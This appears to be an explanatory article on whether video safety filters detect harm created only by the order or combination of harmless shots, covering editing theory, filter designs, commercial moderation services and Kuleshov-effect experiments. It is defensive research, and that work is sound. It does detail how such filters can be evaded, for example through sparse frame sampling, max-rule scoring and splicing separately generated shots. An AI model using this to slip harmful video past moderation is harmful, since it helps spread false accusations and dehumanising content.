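# Can safety filters detect harm that arises only from the order and combination of harmless video shots?

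## How edited video carries meaning and how safety filters read it

Most video that people watch is edited, meaning that someone has cut footage into pieces and joined them in a chosen order. Viewers take meaning from how the pieces are joined as well as from the pieces themselves, so a video can carry an accusation or an insult that no single piece contains. Online platforms and AI companies use automated safety filters to catch hateful, false or dangerous video. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether those filters catch harm that comes from the editing alone.

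Suppose shot P shows a man from a minority group standing on the pavement outside a shop, and shot W shows the shop's broken front window. Putting P before W suggests that the man broke the window, while putting W first suggests that he came along and found it broken. Neither shot alone is likely to break a platform's rules, because the accusation comes only from the order. If the accusation is false, the video blames an innocent man for a crime and feeds a stereotype about his group. But P then W is a fair summary if he did break the window, and nothing in the footage shows whether he did.

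A frame is one still image in a video, and a second of video usually has 24 to 30 frames. A shot is a continuous piece of footage, and a cut is the point where one shot ends and the next begins. If P and W each last three seconds at 25 frames a second, the example has 150 frames, two shots and one cut. Swapping the shots changes the order of the frames but not the images in them.

Real videos have many more cuts. A popular contemporary film has as many as two or three thousand, according to *Sequences in popular cinema generate inconsistent event segmentation*, and only about a tenth of them mark a change of scene. *Perceptual oddities*, a paper on editing and prediction, puts the average shot in present-day English-language films at under four seconds. Viewers mostly follow the cuts without effort, which is partly why an implication made by cutting is easy to absorb and hard to pinpoint.

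### Montage and continuity editing

Film-makers use cuts for two different purposes. In montage, they combine shots to produce an idea that none of the shots conveys alone. In continuity editing, they cut so that viewers take separate shots as one place and one stretch of time. The Soviet director Lev Kuleshov, after whom the most famous demonstration of editing's effects is named, used "montage" more loosely in *Art of the Cinema*, to mean any joining of shots into a predetermined order.

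Continuity editing makes the cuts between shots hard to notice. A scene often opens with an establishing shot, a wide view that shows where everyone is. The camera then moves closer and alternates between the characters, staying on one side of an imaginary line between them. Editors also carry movement across the cut. *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema* gives the example of leftward motion that ends one shot and continues in the next. Kuleshov came to a similar rule after audiences complained that his group's quick cutting was chaos. He decided that the direction of motion in the last frame of one shot should match that in the first frame of the next.

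An editor can also leave out the wide view and let viewers infer how the space fits together, which the film scholar David Bordwell calls constructive editing. In *What happens between shots happens between your ears*, Bordwell (2008) lists the cues that make it work: a consistent background, roughly consistent lighting, the presumption that no time has passed at the cut, a person who looks at something out of frame, a readable facial expression, and shots simple enough to sum up in a short sentence. Most of these are easy to supply for P and W. If the man in P looks off to the left, and W shows similar brickwork in similar afternoon light, a viewer will place him in front of the broken window, even if the shots come from different streets or different years.

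By his own account, Kuleshov built a single scene from shots taken in different places. He filmed the actress Alexandra Khokhlova on a Moscow street and the actor Leonid Obolensky on an embankment about two miles away. On screen, they see each other, smile, and meet on a boulevard in another part of the city. They look up, and the film cuts to a shot of the White House from an American picture. When a later shot shows them climbing the steps of a Moscow cathedral, they appear to be walking up the steps of the White House. While editing, Kuleshov found that he had no shot of their handshake, so he dressed two other people in the actors' overcoats and filmed only the hands. He reports that nobody could see the substitution.

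### Kuleshov's face

Around 1921, Kuleshov and his students ran a series of informal experiments. In the better-known demonstration, they are supposed to have joined a neutral close-up of Ivan Mosjoukine, a star of pre-revolutionary Russian film, to several other shots. The fullest early report is by Kuleshov's pupil Vsevolod Pudovkin, who describes the experiment as a joint one. In a February 1929 London lecture, included in *Film Technique*, Pudovkin says the same close-up came before a plate of soup in one version, a dead woman in a coffin in another, and a little girl with a toy bear in the last. He reports that the audience "raved about the acting" and saw pensiveness over the soup, sorrow at the coffin and a light smile at the child. Viewers' interpretation of an unchanged, neutral face according to the shots around it is now called the Kuleshov effect.

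It is uncertain how much of this happened as told. Kuleshov's own later description, which Bordwell quotes, has a child's coffin in place of the dead woman's and doesn't report what an audience said. In *Art of the Cinema*, he tells a story with almost the reverse design. An actor performed two different reactions, a starving prisoner's delight at soup and a well-fed prisoner's delight at being let out into the sun, and Kuleshov found that viewers could see no difference between the faces however he swapped the shots. Reports also conflict about the source of the Mosjoukine close-up. Ildirar and Ewing, in *Revisiting the Kuleshov Effect with First-Time Viewers*, note that in one version Kuleshov found it in existing film, and in another he shot it specially and told the actor to look blank. The footage of the face experiment is lost, but fragments of the exercise with the two Moscow actors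 survive, without the cut to Washington.

So the demonstration is better treated as the origin of the idea, but the evidence has to come from psychologists' later attempts to recreate the demonstration in the laboratory, which have had mixed results.

In a lesser-known anecdote, Kuleshov describes being fooled himself. In a 1923 film, a frightened priest turns over a portrait of the Tsar as the Red Army arrives, revealing a portrait of Lenin on the back. Kuleshov looked several times and saw Lenin smiling, but when he obtained the portrait, the face was serious.

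Murray Smith, in *The Kuleshov Fallacy* (Oxford University Press, 2018), accepts that the Kuleshov effect is real but disputes the conclusion many film-makers draw from it, that an actor's expression hardly matters. He cites the night drive in *Psycho*, where viewers can read Janet Leigh's lip-biting and brief smile regardless of the music. The content of a shot limits the meanings an editor can give it, so a filter that examines shots one at a time can pick up some of a video's meaning, but not all of it.

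### Harm from order, combination and omission

Even in Pudovkin's account, the face experiment is little evidence about the effect of order, because the neighbouring shot changes between versions. In the same lecture, he gives another example in which only the order changes. He imagines a smiling face, a pointed revolver and a frightened face. The man seems cowardly in that sequence, but brave if the frightened face comes first and the smile last. Pudovkin calls the example crude and doesn't report testing it on an audience, but it has the same structure as P and W.

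Order-dependent harm disappears or changes when the same shots appear in a different order. For example, showing P before W accuses the man, but the reverse order does not.

Combination harm arises from showing certain shots together, in any order. Suppose a video cuts between rats in a sewer and families from a minority group arriving at a railway station. The rats could come from a nature programme and the families from a news report, but together the shots compare the families to vermin.

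Harm by omission comes from an event that the video implies but never shows. For example, one shot might show an empty dog lead hanging on a gate, and another might show a named neighbour's spade standing in a fresh mound of earth. Many viewers will conclude that the neighbour killed the dog, though no shot shows a dog or a killing.

Omission can overlap with the other two. The running example never shows anyone throwing a stone, so the meaning of P then W depends on both order and an unseen event. The lead and the spade also imply an unseen event, but they work in either order. The rats and the families imply no missing event. The distinction matters because, depending on the case, a filter must keep track of sequence, relate one shot to another, or infer what happened off screen.

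In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for all harm that comes from a video's parts together when each part is harmless alone. They list analogy, contrast, narrative progression and off-screen suggestion as ways successive scenes can produce it. Progression seems to depend on order and analogy on combination, but they sort their test videos by subject, such as discrimination or violence, so a single score does not show which of the two a model failed to detect.

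### Where safety filters sit and how they work

A safety filter is any automated system that decides whether a video may be uploaded, shown or generated, or whether a model may answer a user's request about it. On a video platform, the filter checks uploads and may block a video, restrict it or let it through. Filters are also used with multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, video or sound as input. There, the filter checks what a user submits before the model answers. For a video generator, the filter checks the request, the finished video, or both.

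A filter's position affects what it can check. An upload filter receives the edited video, including the joins between shots. A filter on a generator may receive P in one request and W in another, and the user can splice them together afterwards in ordinary editing software. Making the generator's filter better at analyzing finished videos would not help in that case, because the harmful video does not exist yet when the filter runs.

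Designs vary, but a typical filter begins by sampling some of the frames, usually at even intervals, because processing all of them takes a lot of computation. Eight frames from a one-minute video fall 7.5 seconds apart, so a three-second shot placed at random has a 40 per cent chance of being sampled. If W falls between sampled frames, the filter receives only a picture of a man outside a shop.

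After the filter samples frames, a frame classifier scores each one separately for each category of harm, such as violence or hate. Other systems write a description of each frame, or use a multimodal model to judge whether the frames together break the platform's rules. Wang and colleagues describe image tools that label single pictures and newer video systems that use a multimodal model to judge sampled frames. In their view, both are built on the assumption that the harm is directly visible in the actions or events on screen.

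When the scores are separate, the filter combines them, for instance by taking the highest or the average, and compares the result with a threshold. If the frames of P score at most 0.04 for hate, those of W score at most 0.06, and the platform blocks anything above 0.8, the video passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch it, but would also block a great deal of harmless footage of damaged buildings.

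Many platforms also send some videos to human reviewers, often because the score falls in an uncertain middle band or a user has reported the video. A reviewer might see at once what P then W implies. But a video that scores 0.06 falls below that band, so no reviewer watches it unless a user reports it.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful videos it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless videos it flags. Judging a filter requires both rates, because a filter that flags every video has a perfect detection rate and one that flags none has a false-alarm rate of zero.

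Harmful videos are usually a small minority, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless videos than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful, and a filter detects 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It catches 60 harmful videos, misses 40, and flags 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than 3 in 100 of its flags are correct.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy separately for harmful and harmless videos, which comes close to giving both rates. But they count an answer as correct only if the model's verdict and reasoning are both right, so a model that flags a harmful video for the wrong reason gets no credit.

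The most revealing test for order-dependent harm is a matched pair, such as P then W and W then P, in which only one order is harmful. A filter that gives both orders the same verdict flags a harmless video for every harmful one it catches, so its detection rate across such pairs must equal its false-alarm rate, wherever the platform sets the threshold.

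## What different filter designs can detect in principle

Some failures can be predicted from a filter's design without testing it. A filter that discards the order of frames cannot distinguish P then W from W then P, however well it recognizes images. A filter that never compares frames cannot connect the rats with the families. Stating these limits exactly requires a definition of the harm and some simple probability.

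### A definition of distributed implicit harm

Wang and colleagues start with a function S that takes a video, or any piece of one, and returns 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. They divide a video V into components V₁ to Vₖ. V exhibits distributed implicit harm if it meets two conditions:

- **Local safety:** every component is harmless alone, so S(Vᵢ) = 0 for each one.
- **Compositional harm:** some recombination of two or more different components is harmful, so S = 1 for the piece of video that results from joining them.

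If the accusation in the running example is false, then S(P) = 0, S(W) = 0 and S(PW) = 1, where PW means P followed by W. The rats and families example and the dog lead and spade example also meet both conditions. Reversing the shots shows whether the harm in PW depends on their order (S(WP) = 0) or only on their combination (S(WP) = 1).

Wang and colleagues divide videos into pictures and sound as well as into stretches of time. Footage of families arriving at a station and the soundtrack of a pest control advert are each harmless, but playing them together likens the families to pests, as in the earlier example with rats. They leave division by speaker, subtitle track or scene structure to future work.

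Taken literally, the second condition is too broad. It requires only that some recombination of the shots be harmful, even if the uploaded video is not. W then P qualifies because its shots can be rearranged into P then W. So does a video that adds a shot between P and W of a storm blowing a branch through the window. The full video shows that the man didn't break the window, but removing the middle shot implies that he did. A platform has to judge the video as uploaded, so the value that matters for a filter is S(V). This problem probably has little effect on Wang and colleagues' data, because they checked that each harmful test video was harmful as composed.

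Whether harm counts as distributed also depends on the size of the components. If each component is a single frame, an ordinary punch could count as distributed harm, because one frame shows a raised fist and another shows a recoiling head. If the whole sequence of P then W is one component, the local safety condition fails. Treating each shot as a component avoids both results and matches how editors work.

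### Scoring each frame separately

Suppose a frame classifier samples one frame per second from the six-second example and scores each for hate. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Frame scores, in the order shown | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P then W | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| W then P | 0.05, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The two versions must get the same score, because neither the largest of the six frame scores nor their sum depends on order. The same is true of the median and of the number of frames above some threshold. No threshold on any of these scores can therefore block one version and pass the other.

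This design also fails on combination harm, for a different reason. The maximum for a joined video is the larger of the two shots' maxima, and the mean lies between the two shots' means. So if the filter passes each shot alone, it must also pass the two together, given the same sampled frames. Making the filter better at recognizing harmless shots therefore makes it more certain to miss harm that arises from combining them. For example, if the rats score 0.05 and the families 0.02, the pair scores 0.05 under the maximum rule, so any threshold low enough to block the pair would also block the nature programme that the rats came from.

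A cleverer rule for combining the scores wouldn't help much, even one that takes their order into account, such as requiring several high scores in a row. A score of 0.04 could belong to a man on a pavement or a dog on a beach, and a sequence of low scores could come from any of millions of harmless videos. The filter lost the relevant information when it reduced each image to a number. If it kept a description of each image instead, a later step could at least relate "man outside shop" to "broken shop window".

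### Reading the frames together without their order

A model that takes all the frames at once can connect the content of different shots. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training video models to understand motion, proves a limit on how well such a model can perform without access to the order of the frames.

They reduce each clip to its multiset of frames, which keeps repeated images but discards their order. A collection of labelled clips is "order-necessary" for two labels if the multisets have the same distribution under both. The running example satisfies this if every accusing video of the form P then W has a harmless twin of the form W then P, because each multiset then appears equally often under "accusing" and "harmless".

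Luan and colleagues state that, on order-necessary data, no predictor that receives only the bag of frames can do better than always guessing the more common label. In the proof, A stands for accusing, H for harmless and b for a particular bag.

1. By assumption, b is as likely to come from an accusing video as from a harmless one: P(b | A) = P(b | H).
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a video with bag b is accusing is P(b | A)P(A) divided by P(b | A)P(A) + P(b | H)P(H).
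3. The equal terms cancel. What remains is P(A) divided by P(A) + P(H), which is the share of accusing videos before anyone looks at a frame.
4. The best guess for b is therefore the commoner label, and it is right as often as that label is common. The same holds for every other bag, so no average over bags can be higher.

The limit also applies to a model that receives the frames in random order, because a random shuffle adds no information about the label. If half the videos are accusing and half are harmless, an order-blind model can be right at most 50 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent are accusing, a model can be right 70 per cent of the time by always answering "accusing", and no order-blind model can do better.

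Luan and colleagues build data of this kind by playing clips backwards. A reversed clip contains the same frames, but an object that was speeding up now slows down, so the correct label changes. For edited video, swapping the shots is better, because reversing the whole video would also make the man walk backwards. The proof also holds for swapped shots, since it depends only on the two versions containing the same images.

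The proposition implies that no order-blind design can detect order-dependent harm in matched pairs. This includes the frame classifier, a model that averages its internal representations of the frames, and even the most capable multimodal model if it receives shuffled input. Better image recognition or more training data wouldn't change this limit.

The limit does not apply to combination harm, because swapping the shots leaves the label unchanged. A video with both rats and families contains a different set of shots from a video with only one of them, so an order-blind model could in principle classify every such video correctly. It would still have to recognize the comparison, which takes knowledge of how people use such images. It could also detect the harm in the dog lead and spade example if it can infer the unseen killing. An order-blind model cannot detect an implied event only when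 the implication depends on the order of the shots, as with the unseen stone in P then W.

The ceiling applies to matched pairs, which a platform's uploads don't come in. Perhaps 80 per cent of the videos that join these two kinds of shot put the man first, because people who want to accuse someone have more reason to combine the shots. An order-blind filter could then flag every such video and be right 80 per cent of the time. It would catch all the accusations but also block every video that showed the broken window first.

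A filter that behaves this way can score well on a test set without twins and so appear to recognise order. Luan and colleagues warn of the same problem in training data. Even if the right answer for each clip depends on its order, a model may be able to predict that answer from something else, such as length if the clips that speed up also tend to be shorter. They therefore state their criterion for a whole distribution of clips instead of for one clip at a time.

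### Clues to order inside the frames

Real frames often contain clues to their order, such as an advancing street clock, lengthening shadows, or a window that is whole in one frame and broken in the next. Luan and colleagues note earlier work showing that the direction of time is visible in footage, so a model given unordered frames could perhaps sort them.

A model could often work out the order of shuffled frames from a single shot. If the shot shows a man walking towards a shop, for example, his position and the direction he is facing would probably be enough. But such clues indicate when events happened in front of the camera, while order-dependent harm depends on when the editor shows them.

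Suppose both shots come from security cameras that print the time in a corner of the picture, 14:02 on the shot of the broken window and 14:10 on the shot of the man. A model given the frames without their order can infer that the window was already broken when the man arrived. It still cannot determine whether the video misleads viewers by showing the man first or correctly shows the window first, because both versions contain the same printed times.

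The proof still holds in this case because it places no restriction on what the images show, and any clue in P then W is also in W then P. Clues can invalidate it only if changing the order also changes the frames, as happens when an editor fades the opening shot up from black, runs a counter along the bottom of the screen, or puts the caption "minutes later" on whichever shot comes second. The bags then differ between the two versions, the assumption in step 1 fails, and a model that reads the frames jointly could recover the order. A frame classifier still couldn't, because it would score the captioned frame independently of the other shot. Anyone building matched pairs to test a filter should therefore swap the finished shots, captions included, rather than edit each version separately.

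Most multimodal models receive their frames in sequence, so the proposition doesn't limit them directly. It still helps in judging them, because any accuracy above the majority guess on matched pairs must come from using the order.

### When evenly spaced frames include both shots

A model can use the order of two shots only if it receives frames from both. If a filter takes k evenly spaced frames from a video that lasts L seconds, the frames are L/k seconds apart. *Caved or Convinced* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how video models respond to users' claims about which of two events came first, defines an event's coverage ratio as its length divided by this spacing. The event can fall entirely between two frames, and so be missed, if and only if the ratio is below 1.

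Suppose P and W last three seconds each and run back to back in a one-minute video. A filter that samples eight frames, 7.5 seconds apart, can take at most one from the six seconds the two shots cover, so it never gets a frame from both. If the pair's position is random, the filter gets a frame from one of the shots 80 per cent of the time and from neither 20 per cent of the time.

With 12 frames, the spacing falls to five seconds, and the filter captures both shots 20 per cent of the time. With 16 frames, it captures both 60 per cent of the time, and with 20, the spacing matches the length of a shot, so it always captures both. A filter that samples eight frames a minute therefore cannot detect the accusation in this video from the order of its shots, however good its model is. One that samples 20 receives the necessary shots, though it may still miss the accusation.

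The time between the shots also matters. If other footage separates them, so that W begins exactly 7.5 seconds after P, the eight sampled frames include both shots 40 per cent of the time and neither 60 per cent. Cao and colleagues use this arrangement to build pairs of videos in which two events swap positions. When both events fall between the sampled frames, the model receives identical input from the two videos, so it cannot distinguish them.

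Sampling more frames costs more. AWS's *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*, a guide to Amazon's content-moderation service, puts the cost of checking 200 videos as separate images at $338.40 when sampling one frame per second and $676.80 when sampling two.

Computation rises faster with the number of frames for models that read frames jointly, because all the frames have to fit into one input. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports that InternVL2, an open multimodal model, uses 256 tokens (units of model input) per frame. Eight frames take 2,048 tokens. A one-minute video at two frames per second takes 30,720, and the model must relate them to one another. A frame classifier can process the same 120 frames one at a time. There is therefore more reason to skip frames with the designs that could connect two shots, and they may receive only one of the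 shots.

Very short videos mostly avoid the problem of sparse sampling. Eight frames from a ten-second clip are 1.25 seconds apart, close enough to include both P and W. Wang and colleagues tested three models on their own short videos and found that increasing the sample from eight frames to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, so sparse sampling can't explain the models' failures on those videos.

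### What commercial filters judge

Several large technology companies sell filters to other businesses, and their documentation shows what unit of video each filter evaluates. The biggest platforms run their own systems, so these products are a better guide to what smaller sites can buy than to what the biggest platforms use.

According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos*, the explicit-content detector in its Video Intelligence service judges each frame separately, using only the picture and not the soundtrack. It looks only for adult content. It returns a list of times, each with a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the sample output, the frames are about a second apart and there is no verdict on the whole video, so the customer has to decide how to combine the frame ratings.

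Amazon Rekognition covers more kinds of harm, including violence and hate symbols. It samples about two frames per second, which is enough to include nearly any shot, so both P and W would reach it. According to AWS, its video service uses the same machine-learning model as its image service, then filters out stray false positives. On 200 videos, AWS compared the video service with sending sampled frames to the image service individually. Accuracy was similar, as AWS expected given the shared model. The video service should have done better if it drew important information from the relation between frames. As AWS describes it, the filtering step can only remove flags, so it wouldn't help with a video in which no frame looks harmful.

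Rekognition's customers can also check speech, but in a separate step. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* suggests converting the speech to text with Amazon Transcribe and searching the text for profanity or hate speech. Sound and pictures are then judged separately, as two shots are under the maximum rule. The station footage passes the image check and the pest-control advert passes the text check, but no check considers them together.

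Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covers text and images, and Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes charges per text record and per image. Each image request returns a severity level for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Microsoft's *QuickStart* adds that the service extracts only the first frame of an animated image. In the running example, an animation of P then W would therefore get the score of a man on a pavement, and W then P would get the score of a broken window. The verdict could change with the order, but only because the service ignores the second shot. If anything, the broken window is more likely to get a high score, even though W then P is the harmless order.

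OpenAI's moderation model doesn't accept video or audio, according to OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page, so a developer would have to extract frames and submit them as images. That wouldn't help with the running example. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists hate, harassment and illicit behaviour as text-only categories, while violence, self-harm and most sexual content also cover images. An image sent without text scores 0 in the text-only categories, according to OpenAI's moderation guide. P and W would each score 0 for hate regardless of what they show, as would a photograph of a hateful banner.

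None of these four companies' pages describes a rule for turning frame results into a verdict on a video, but a smaller vendor's does. Moderation API's *Analyze videos* explains that the service samples frames at an interval the customer can choose, applies its image policies to each frame, and flags the video if any frame is flagged. This is the maximum rule. Its selling point is that any policy that works on images also works on video with no further set-up, but the rule can detect only harm that is visible in a single image.

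A business could send a series of frames to a general-purpose multimodal model with instructions to judge them together. In principle, this would allow a filter to relate one shot to another, and three systems in the research literature work roughly this way.

### Systems that use multimodal models

SafeWatch, from the University of Chicago and collaborators, comes closest to treating a video as an edited sequence. A small network divides the video into events, and the system takes one frame from each. SafeWatch selects frames this way because evenly spaced frames can miss critical moments, while most of the work of processing every frame is redundant. The network is based on TransNetV2, which detects cuts between shots, so it may well separate P from W and keep a frame from each. SafeWatch then joins the frames in time order into one input, which the model processes together with the platform's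 written policies. The model produces a description of the video, a yes or no for each policy, and an explanation.

Nothing in SafeWatch's overall design rules out detecting harm from order, combination or omission, but two of its steps might discard the evidence. First, the designers trained the network that divides the video to find events containing potentially unsafe behaviour, and neither P nor W contains any. Second, for each policy, SafeWatch keeps only the parts of the frames that seem most relevant to that policy. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because signs of a violation are sparse in most videos, and they report that discarding up to 90 per cent of the visual tokens lowered performance by less than 1 per cent. This pruning suits harm visible in one place, such as a gun in the corner of a frame, but it might remove a man standing on a pavement, who is half of the accusation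 yet has no obvious relevance to a policy on hate. Chen and colleagues didn't test how pruning affects the detection of this kind of harm, so the effect is unknown.

Chen and colleagues' comparison systems have a firmer limit. Some were image filters, such as LlavaGuard, that could not take video. The team gave these filters evenly spaced frames and applied the maximum rule to the yes-or-no verdicts, flagging a video if any frame was judged to break a policy.

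KuaiMod filters videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that it checks about 600,000 videos a day. It receives several frames from each video, along with the title, on-screen text, a transcript of the speech and users' comments. The model first turns the frames into a single description of the video. It then checks the description, title, on-screen text and transcript in turn for explicit violations. If the case is still uncertain, it reads the comments before deciding.

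Much of what KuaiMod can detect depends on how that description is worded. "A man stands outside a shop, and then its window is broken" preserves the implication of P then W, which a later step could question. "The video shows a man and a shop with a broken window" loses it, because the same sentence also describes W then P. The model might still recover the implication from the frames, which remain part of its input, but Lu and colleagues designed the later steps to work mainly from text. The instruction to look for explicit violations also directs the model away from anything the video only implies.

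KuaiMod reads text and pictures together, so it can detect some harm that neither contains alone, such as a cruel title on an innocent clip. It was right 92.4 per cent of the time on Lu and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 videos. But much of the accuracy in this kind of moderation seems to come from text. On the same benchmark, a small model that read only text scored 74.0 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that could also use the images. High accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a filter can follow the pictures from one shot to the next.

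Viewer comments may be KuaiMod's best means of detecting harm that arises from editing. If viewers write that the man in the video broke the window, the model can read this in the comments without having to infer it from the shots. But this works only after people have watched the video and commented on it, so it can't help a filter that checks uploads before anyone sees them.

*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a system that TikTok has put into production. Wang and colleagues group it with SafeWatch and KuaiMod as systems that sample frames and have a multimodal model judge them. It is a cascade in which a router passes only some of the content to the multimodal model, which is expensive to run. The paper lists the router as a limitation because it can cause the system to miss violations.

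Distributed implicit harm could make that weakness worse, because a cascade can catch only what its first stage passes on. Suppose the router forwards only 30 per cent of videos like P then W because nothing in them looks suspicious, and the multimodal model recognizes 60 per cent of those it receives. The system then catches 18 per cent. If the router scores frames separately, the limits of a frame classifier apply to the whole system, however capable the multimodal model is.

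## Experiments on how surrounding shots change the reading of a face

The limits of a filter's design matter only if viewers take meaning from how shots are joined. Psychologists have tested this mainly with Kuleshov's arrangement, a blank face next to an emotional scene. Viewers usually rate the person's valence (how negative or positive the feeling is) and arousal (how calm or excited the person seems). They may also pick the emotion from a list. If the answers change with the scene while the faces stay equally blank, the scene caused the change.

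### Early attempts

The first modern attempt, by the film scholars Prince and Hensley in 1992, found no effect. They remade the coffin, soup and child sequences with a new actor. *The Auditory Kuleshov Effect* (Baranowski and Hecht, 2017) reports that 137 students each judged a single sequence. Most chose "no emotion" from a list that also included hunger. Those who saw an emotion didn't pick the one the scene suggested, according to *How Context Influences Our Perception of Emotional Faces* (Calbi, Heimann and colleagues, 2017).

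This is weak evidence against the effect, because one answer per person gives little information. If the students were split evenly, about 46 saw each version. Even if the right scene raised the share of viewers naming the expected emotion from 10 to 25 per cent, an experiment of that size would miss the difference about half the time. Bruni's undergraduate thesis, *Re-Examining the Kuleshov Effect* (2015), points out that Prince and Hensley also gave no statistical analysis. Bruni had 150 students rate ten clips each for eight emotions, and found differences for only some of the emotions.

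In 2006, Mobbs and colleagues showed 14 people in a brain scanner a positive, negative or neutral scene, followed by a face that was blank or very slightly emotional. People rated the faces as happier after positive scenes and sadder after negative ones, and the scans showed changes in the amygdala and other regions that process emotion. The team left four to eight seconds between scene and face instead of cutting directly, because the scanner can't easily separate responses to two images in quick succession.

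Mobbs and colleagues also told viewers that the face was a response to the scene, according to *An examination of the Kuleshov effect using still photographs* (Mullennix, Barber and Cory, 2019). Viewers of an edited film have to make that connection themselves, so the experiment shows how people use a link between two shots but not whether they would have made it without being told.

### Faces that appear to look at the scene

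In *Does the Kuleshov Effect Really Exist?*, Barratt, Rédei and colleagues (2016) treated Kuleshov's sequence as point-of-view editing to make the link between face and object visible on screen. In this kind of editing, a shot of someone looking out of frame and a shot of an object together show what the person is looking at. The researchers showed 36 people 24 sequences each, with scenes meant to suggest happiness, sadness, hunger, fear or desire, plus a control condition. For every emotion, participants chose the matching name more often than any other.

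The ratings moved in the expected directions, but Baranowski and Hecht note that the shifts were statistically significant only for sadness and desire. Eye tracking didn't show the expected differences between emotions in where people looked on the face. Barratt and colleagues cautiously concluded that "some sort of Kuleshov effect does in fact exist".

Calbi and colleagues simplified this design in 2017 and used moving footage for every scene. Each six-second sequence showed a face for 1.5 seconds, a scene for three seconds, and the same face again for 1.5 seconds. The faces were photographs in three-quarter profile, with a slow zoom to give some movement. Frightening scenes included snakes, a growling dog and war. Happy scenes showed puppies and newborn babies, and neutral ones were mostly views of town and country. Twenty-eight Italian volunteers each watched 18 sequences, first rating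 the faces and then naming the emotion.

On a nine-point scale, people rated faces 1.25 points lower for valence and 1.29 points higher for arousal when they were paired with a frightening scene rather than a neutral one. Happy scenes made no reliable difference to either rating. Calbi and colleagues suspect that their happy scenes, which showed puppies and babies, were too mild, since Barratt's team got a clear result with scenes of desire. Both frightening and happy scenes did change which emotion people named, as these figures from the experiment show.

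| Emotion named | Frightening scene | Neutral scene | Happy scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 24.4% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| Happiness | 4.8% | 20.2% | 35.7% |
| Sadness | 22.6% | 25.0% | 11.3% |
| Other | 16.1% | 23.8% | 17.3% |

The list had no "neutral" option, so anyone who thought a face looked blank had to name an emotion or choose "other". This probably explains why people called a quarter of the faces sad after a neutral scene of the countryside. The answers after neutral scenes are a better baseline than the one Calbi and colleagues use, which is the 14.3 per cent that each of the seven options would get by chance. Compared with the neutral scenes, a frightening scene raised the choice of "fear" by 13 percentage points, and a happy scene raised "happiness" by 15.5. The scene therefore shifted roughly one judgement in seven towards the expected emotion, but three-quarters of the answers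 after a frightening scene were still something other than fear.

### Does the face itself look different?

A viewer might call a blank face frightened because it looks frightened to them, or because they assume that anyone facing a snake would be. In *How context influences the interpretation of facial expressions*, Calbi, Siri and colleagues (2019) tried to tell which by recording electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while people watched 288 sequences of the same kind. They analysed brain recordings from 19 people and ratings from 18. Frightening scenes again lowered the valence ratings, by 0.93 points, and this time happy scenes raised them, by 0.46.

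The brain recordings fitted the second explanation better. About 170 milliseconds after a face appears, EEG shows a dip called the N170. A slower wave, the late positive potential, follows from roughly 300 milliseconds and is usually larger for emotional faces than for blank ones. In the experiment, the N170 was larger after neutral scenes. The late positive potential was larger after emotional scenes, but about the same size after frightening and happy ones. If emotional scenes had made the blank face look emotional, both signals should have been larger after those scenes, and probably largest after frightening ones.

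Calbi and colleagues interpret this as a response to a mismatch between the emotional face that the scene leads viewers to expect and the blank one that appears. In their view, the brain registers the face as neutral, but viewers still think the person has the feeling that the situation calls for. This interpretation is plausible but not firm, because the scene cut straight to the face and differences between the scenes may have carried over into the early signals.

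The ratings have a different weakness, which Calbi and colleagues acknowledge. Participants may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find and answered accordingly. This was easy to guess because they repeatedly saw blank faces paired with things like a snake or a puppy.

### A version shot as film

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reexamining the Kuleshov effect*, shot their own material with a professional director, because photographs with a slow zoom are a poor substitute for film and faces from a photograph library don't share a background with the scenes. They filmed actors with relaxed faces in front of a blue screen, looking just beside the camera. They then replaced the blue with footage or pictures taken where they had filmed the matching scene, and adjusted the brightness and contrast to fit. The scenes included a murder, a ghost, a printer, a bus stop and an attractive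 girl. Each lasted four seconds, with two seconds of the face before and after.

Fifty-nine people watched 30 of these silent, black-and-white sequences on a laptop. On a scale from −1 (fearful) to 1 (happy), they rated the faces −0.45 on average with frightening scenes, 0.07 with neutral ones and 0.27 with happy ones. Seven of them had heard of the Kuleshov effect, and their ratings didn't differ reliably from the others'. The scenes changed whether the actors' emotion seemed positive or negative, but not how intense it seemed.

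Another 31 people watched the same films in a brain scanner, with gaps of four to six seconds between the shots. On a scale from −4 to 4, their average ratings were −1.48, −0.16 and 0.89. The scans are harder to interpret because activity in many regions differed between the first and second appearance of the face even with neutral scenes, where viewers saw no emotion. Direct comparisons with the neutral condition showed further differences, but not in the amygdala, which Mobbs's team had singled out.

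These are among the largest shifts in the literature, but the design may have inflated them. Cao and colleagues showed all ten sequences of one emotion together, which makes the pattern easier to notice and lets a mood build up. They also used each actor only once, so the frightening scenes and the happy scenes were paired with different people's faces. Twelve raters had found no significant difference between the groups of faces, but this is a weaker control than using the same face throughout.

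The matched backgrounds cause a subtler problem, because a face in front of the setting of a horror scene might look more fearful than the same face at a bus stop, even without a cut. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from the background in the face shot. A frame classifier could in principle detect that part, but not the part that comes from the neighbouring shot.

### Photographs with no link to the face

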